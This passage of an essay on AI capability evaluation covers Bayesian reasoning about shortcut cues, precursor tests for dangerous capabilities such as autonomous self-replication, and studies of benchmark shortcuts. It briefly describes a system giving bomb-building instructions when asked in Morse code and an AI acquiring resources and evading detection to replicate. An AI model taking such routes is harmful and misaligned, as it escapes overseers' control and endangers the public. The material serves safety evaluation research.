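In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) collects evidence that gives this reply some support. In one study, language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments from abstracts better than experts did. Models trained on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order then did slightly better than models trained on the normal text, so the success cannot have depended on reading the articles as people do. On the science benchmark GPQA, models scored about the same on the hardest questions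 as on the easier ones, whereas experts outscored other people by much more on the hardest questions.

These findings show that the models work differently, which Millière and Rathkopf would readily accept. Showing whether the methods also fail more easily requires separate tests under changed conditions. Fodor cites such tests too, but his evidence stops at early 2025. The reply is best taken as a reason to test an unfamiliar method over a wider range before trusting it, not as a reason to deny that it works in the cases where it has succeeded.

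### How far a result moves the odds

The value of a test depends on how often models with the skill pass it and how often models without the skill pass it. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has the skill before the test, $h$ the pass rate with the skill, and $f$ the pass rate without it. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}, \qquad P(\text{skill} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p\,(1-h)}{p\,(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

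The following figures are invented. All three tests start from even odds, so $p$ is 50%.

| | Pass rate with the skill | Pass rate without it | Chance of the skill after a pass | Chance of the skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with strong cues | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Test with few cues | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Test that hides the skill | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

On the test with strong cues, a pass raises the probability that the model has the skill only from 50% to 60%. If the testers make the test harder to pass without the skill, reducing the pass rate of unskilled models from 60% to 10%, the same performance raises the probability to 90%.

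A test can give fairly good evidence when a model passes and poor evidence when it fails, or the reverse. After a failure on the test with strong cues, the probability that the model has the skill drops to 20%, because skilled models rarely fail when they can also use the cues. Half of the skilled models fail the test that hides the skill, so a failure there still leaves a 36% chance that the model has the skill.

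Adding test items does not necessarily give stronger evidence of a skill. If models with the skill pass each test 90% of the time, models without it pass 60% of the time, and the results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that a model has the skill by 1.5. Ten passes would then raise the probability to about 98%. But if one shortcut works on all ten tests, a model that passes the first by using it will pass the rest too, so ten passes are little more evidence than one. The hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs in SNLI reflected the habits of the people who wrote them, so the dataset's size did not prevent shortcuts from working.

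### Tests meant as early warnings

The difference between a pass and a failure matters most when a test concerns a dangerous capability. Testers can't safely or cheaply try out a whole attack or escape, so they test abilities that seem to lead up to one. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these "precursory capabilities". It proposes that developers break each dangerous capability into such parts, treat each part as an early warning before a "red line" (a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards), and report it to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal it.

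*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus (2025)* makes the assumption behind this explicit by describing precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, without which the dangerous action is "simply impossible". It calls for standards bodies to agree on a list of them. Developers have used similar reasoning. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety (2025)*, Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", one of which concerns models that can acquire the resources to run more copies of themselves. Its evaluations are meant to warn early when a model is approaching such a level. Pistillo and Stix report that under Anthropic's policy of late 2024, the company would attest in a report that a model was "sufficiently far" from each of its thresholds.

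Warning about a model's capabilities requires different evidence from offering reassurance about them. If a model passes a precursor test by using a cue, the false alarm wastes time and may delay the release. If it fails despite having the skill, the developer may release a dangerous model. Published guidance in 2025 and 2026 therefore treats failures with caution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It gives the example of a system that reliably provided bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a behavior researchers discovered only after the system's release.

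*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations (2025)* recommends treating a test result as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin, since better prompts or supporting software could bring out more capability. It also argues for testing models before developers add safeguards. This removes one reason a model might fail despite having the skill, which is that it was trained to refuse dangerous requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* likewise describes the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

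The lower bound applies to behaviour, not necessarily to the skill that testers infer from it. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can break into that computer, but a score of 50% on multiple-choice biology questions may overstate a model's knowledge, because the questions can contain cues to the answer, as some in WMDP did. A precursor test can therefore overstate or understate a skill, and a safety margin covers only one of these errors.

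Agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass makes it harder for a developer to attribute an unwelcome pass to a shortcut or an unwelcome failure to the prompt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful? (2025)* advises evaluators to derive the threshold from a specific threat and set it while they design the test, instead of debating it when the results arrive. Shortcuts and poor prompts do sometimes explain results, so the plan should also include an experiment to check for them.

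Passing every precursor test does not show that a system can do the whole task, either. One example is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* finds a substantial gap between carrying out the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions, where the system would have to acquire resources, evade detection and overcome other obstacles in sequence. The same gap appears on a smaller scale in models that correctly answered every control question about Alice's family but not the question about her brother.

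### When the sub-skill is not necessary

A failed precursor test rules out the dangerous task only if the model really lacks the sub-skill and the task really requires it. Let $p$ now be the chance that the model has the sub-skill in spite of its failure. Let $a$ be the chance that it can do the hard task if it has the sub-skill, and $b$ the chance if it does not. The overall chance is

$$P(\text{hard task}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

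If the sub-skill is necessary, $b$ is zero. Suppose $p$ is 10%, as after a failure on the test with few cues, and $a$ is 50%. The model then has a 5% chance of being able to do the hard task. If the model has another way of doing the task that would work 20% of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 23%.

| Chance that the sub-skill is present despite the failure | Hard task, if the sub-skill is necessary | Hard task, if another way works 20% of the time |
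|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | 31% |
| 10% | 5% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% |

As the last row shows, even if testers were certain that the sub-skill was missing, the chance of success on the hard task would still be 20%. Better tests of the sub-skill couldn't lower that figure, so testers would have to look for the other way to do the task.

People often judge what a task requires by how humans do it, and such judgements have a poor record with machines. Recognising whole shapes seemed necessary for recognising objects, but BagNets did well on ImageNet from small patches. Carrying seems necessary for adding 36 and 59, but Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 95 without it. Earlier work had suggested that a network needs feedback connections, which send information back to earlier stages, for certain visual reasoning tasks. Experiments by Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when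 comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, indicated that feedback might not be necessary.

Fodor makes a related point about FrontierMath, a benchmark of new mathematics problems. Its makers stated that the problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. He argues that this may be true for people but not for language models, just as chess once seemed to require general intelligence. He is warning against reading too much into a pass, but the warning applies equally to a failed precursor test. If a model can do the hard task without the insight, a test showing that it lacks the insight doesn't show that it can't do the task.

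Some skills are necessary whatever method a system uses. For example, a system cannot copy itself to another machine if it cannot get its files there. But it may not need to write the transfer program unaided, since it might find one online or persuade a person to help. The "but for" argument is safest when every route to the harm requires the tested skill, and weakest when the skill is only part of how a human expert would proceed.

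### What each check can establish

The checks for shortcuts are attempts to estimate how often a model would pass without the skill or fail despite having it, but no single check establishes both probabilities.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-only baseline | That part of each item contains usable cues | Whether the full model uses them, and whether there are cues the baseline cannot detect |
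| Altered items | Whether answers change with the cue or with the content | Whether the change made the item harder, and whether other cues remain |
| Brief fine-tuning | That a little training is enough for a high score | Whether the training brought out the skill, taught it, or taught a cue |
| Inspection of internals | Which parts of the network an answer depends on, if researchers also change them | Whether the method works on problems outside the experiment |

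A low cue-only score does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each premise in a natural-language inference dataset and another to each hypothesis. The two words together were an obvious cue to the label, but neither word revealed it alone.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
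|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels once, so neither code word A nor code word B alone helps a model predict the label. But a model given both can score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

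Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in SNLI. BERT got 70.1% of items right when it saw only the hypothesis, and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, so it solved about 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Captions in the training data that mention a camera often describe smiling children, so the model correctly chose "contradiction". The guess is reasonable, because children tend to smile for cameras, but it is not an inference from the premise.

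A high cue-only score can mislead in the opposite way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected items that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly ones whose label a cue could give away. They then edited the context by hand so that the correct label changed but the cue stayed. For example, they changed a girl leading an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis that she was riding in a desert went from a contradiction to an entailment. RoBERTa, trained on the original data with all its cues, labelled more than 70% of the edited items correctly in every category except changes from neutral to entailment, where it got 42%. It evidently used the context in most cases. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong cue-only baseline is a warning that a model might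 ignore the context but doesn't prove that it does.

CLADDER, a test of causal reasoning, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, so testers can produce new items that no model has memorised. Models released in 2026 often score above 90% on it. The earlier study that predicted benchmark answers by counting words rated CLADDER among the tests least open to shortcuts, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found many. One common type of question can almost always be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an "increase" or a "decrease". A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, scored 87% overall using surface features. The earlier check probably missed this because a weighted sum of words cannot compare two numbers.

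To see whether language models rely on such patterns, Clarke and colleagues deleted information from the questions. When they removed the background and the description of which variables affect which, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This suggests that the models rely on patterns but doesn't prove it, because a model might have assumed the most common arrangement, as a student might. Removing all the probabilities was a stronger test because it should have left the models guessing, but they still scored at least 11 points above chance. In one question, deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

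The same models did no better than guessing on CounterBench, another set of yes-or-no causal questions, scoring between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% there. CounterBench must therefore also contain usable cues, which the language models did not use. Their scores are consistent with a lack of causal reasoning, but something about the format could also have masked an ability to reason causally.

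Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four models that had probably never seen CLADDER. The models began at 52% to 64%, all exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and all exceeded 94% after 16,000. Taken alone, this jump could mean that the training drew out an ability the models already had. But the models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion weights and improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning the generator's patterns. New items from the same generator contain the same patterns, so testing on them cannot show which explanation is right.

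Fine-tuning is more informative when it can change only a small part of the network, as when researchers retrained just the last layer of the bird classifiers. A test of dangerous capability can be useful even if it doesn't show whether the skill was there before fine-tuning. If a small amount of training produces the dangerous behaviour on realistic tasks, people with access to the weights could produce it too.

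Millière and Rathkopf point out that looking inside the network is the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle is suppressing a skill, because the experimenter may find both the method and whatever interferes with it. They also warn that researchers can detect a feature that contributes little to what the network does. A classifier that reads the right answer from a model's activity shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses that information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they switched off the neurons for particular rules. Even then, the result holds only for the kinds of problem tested.
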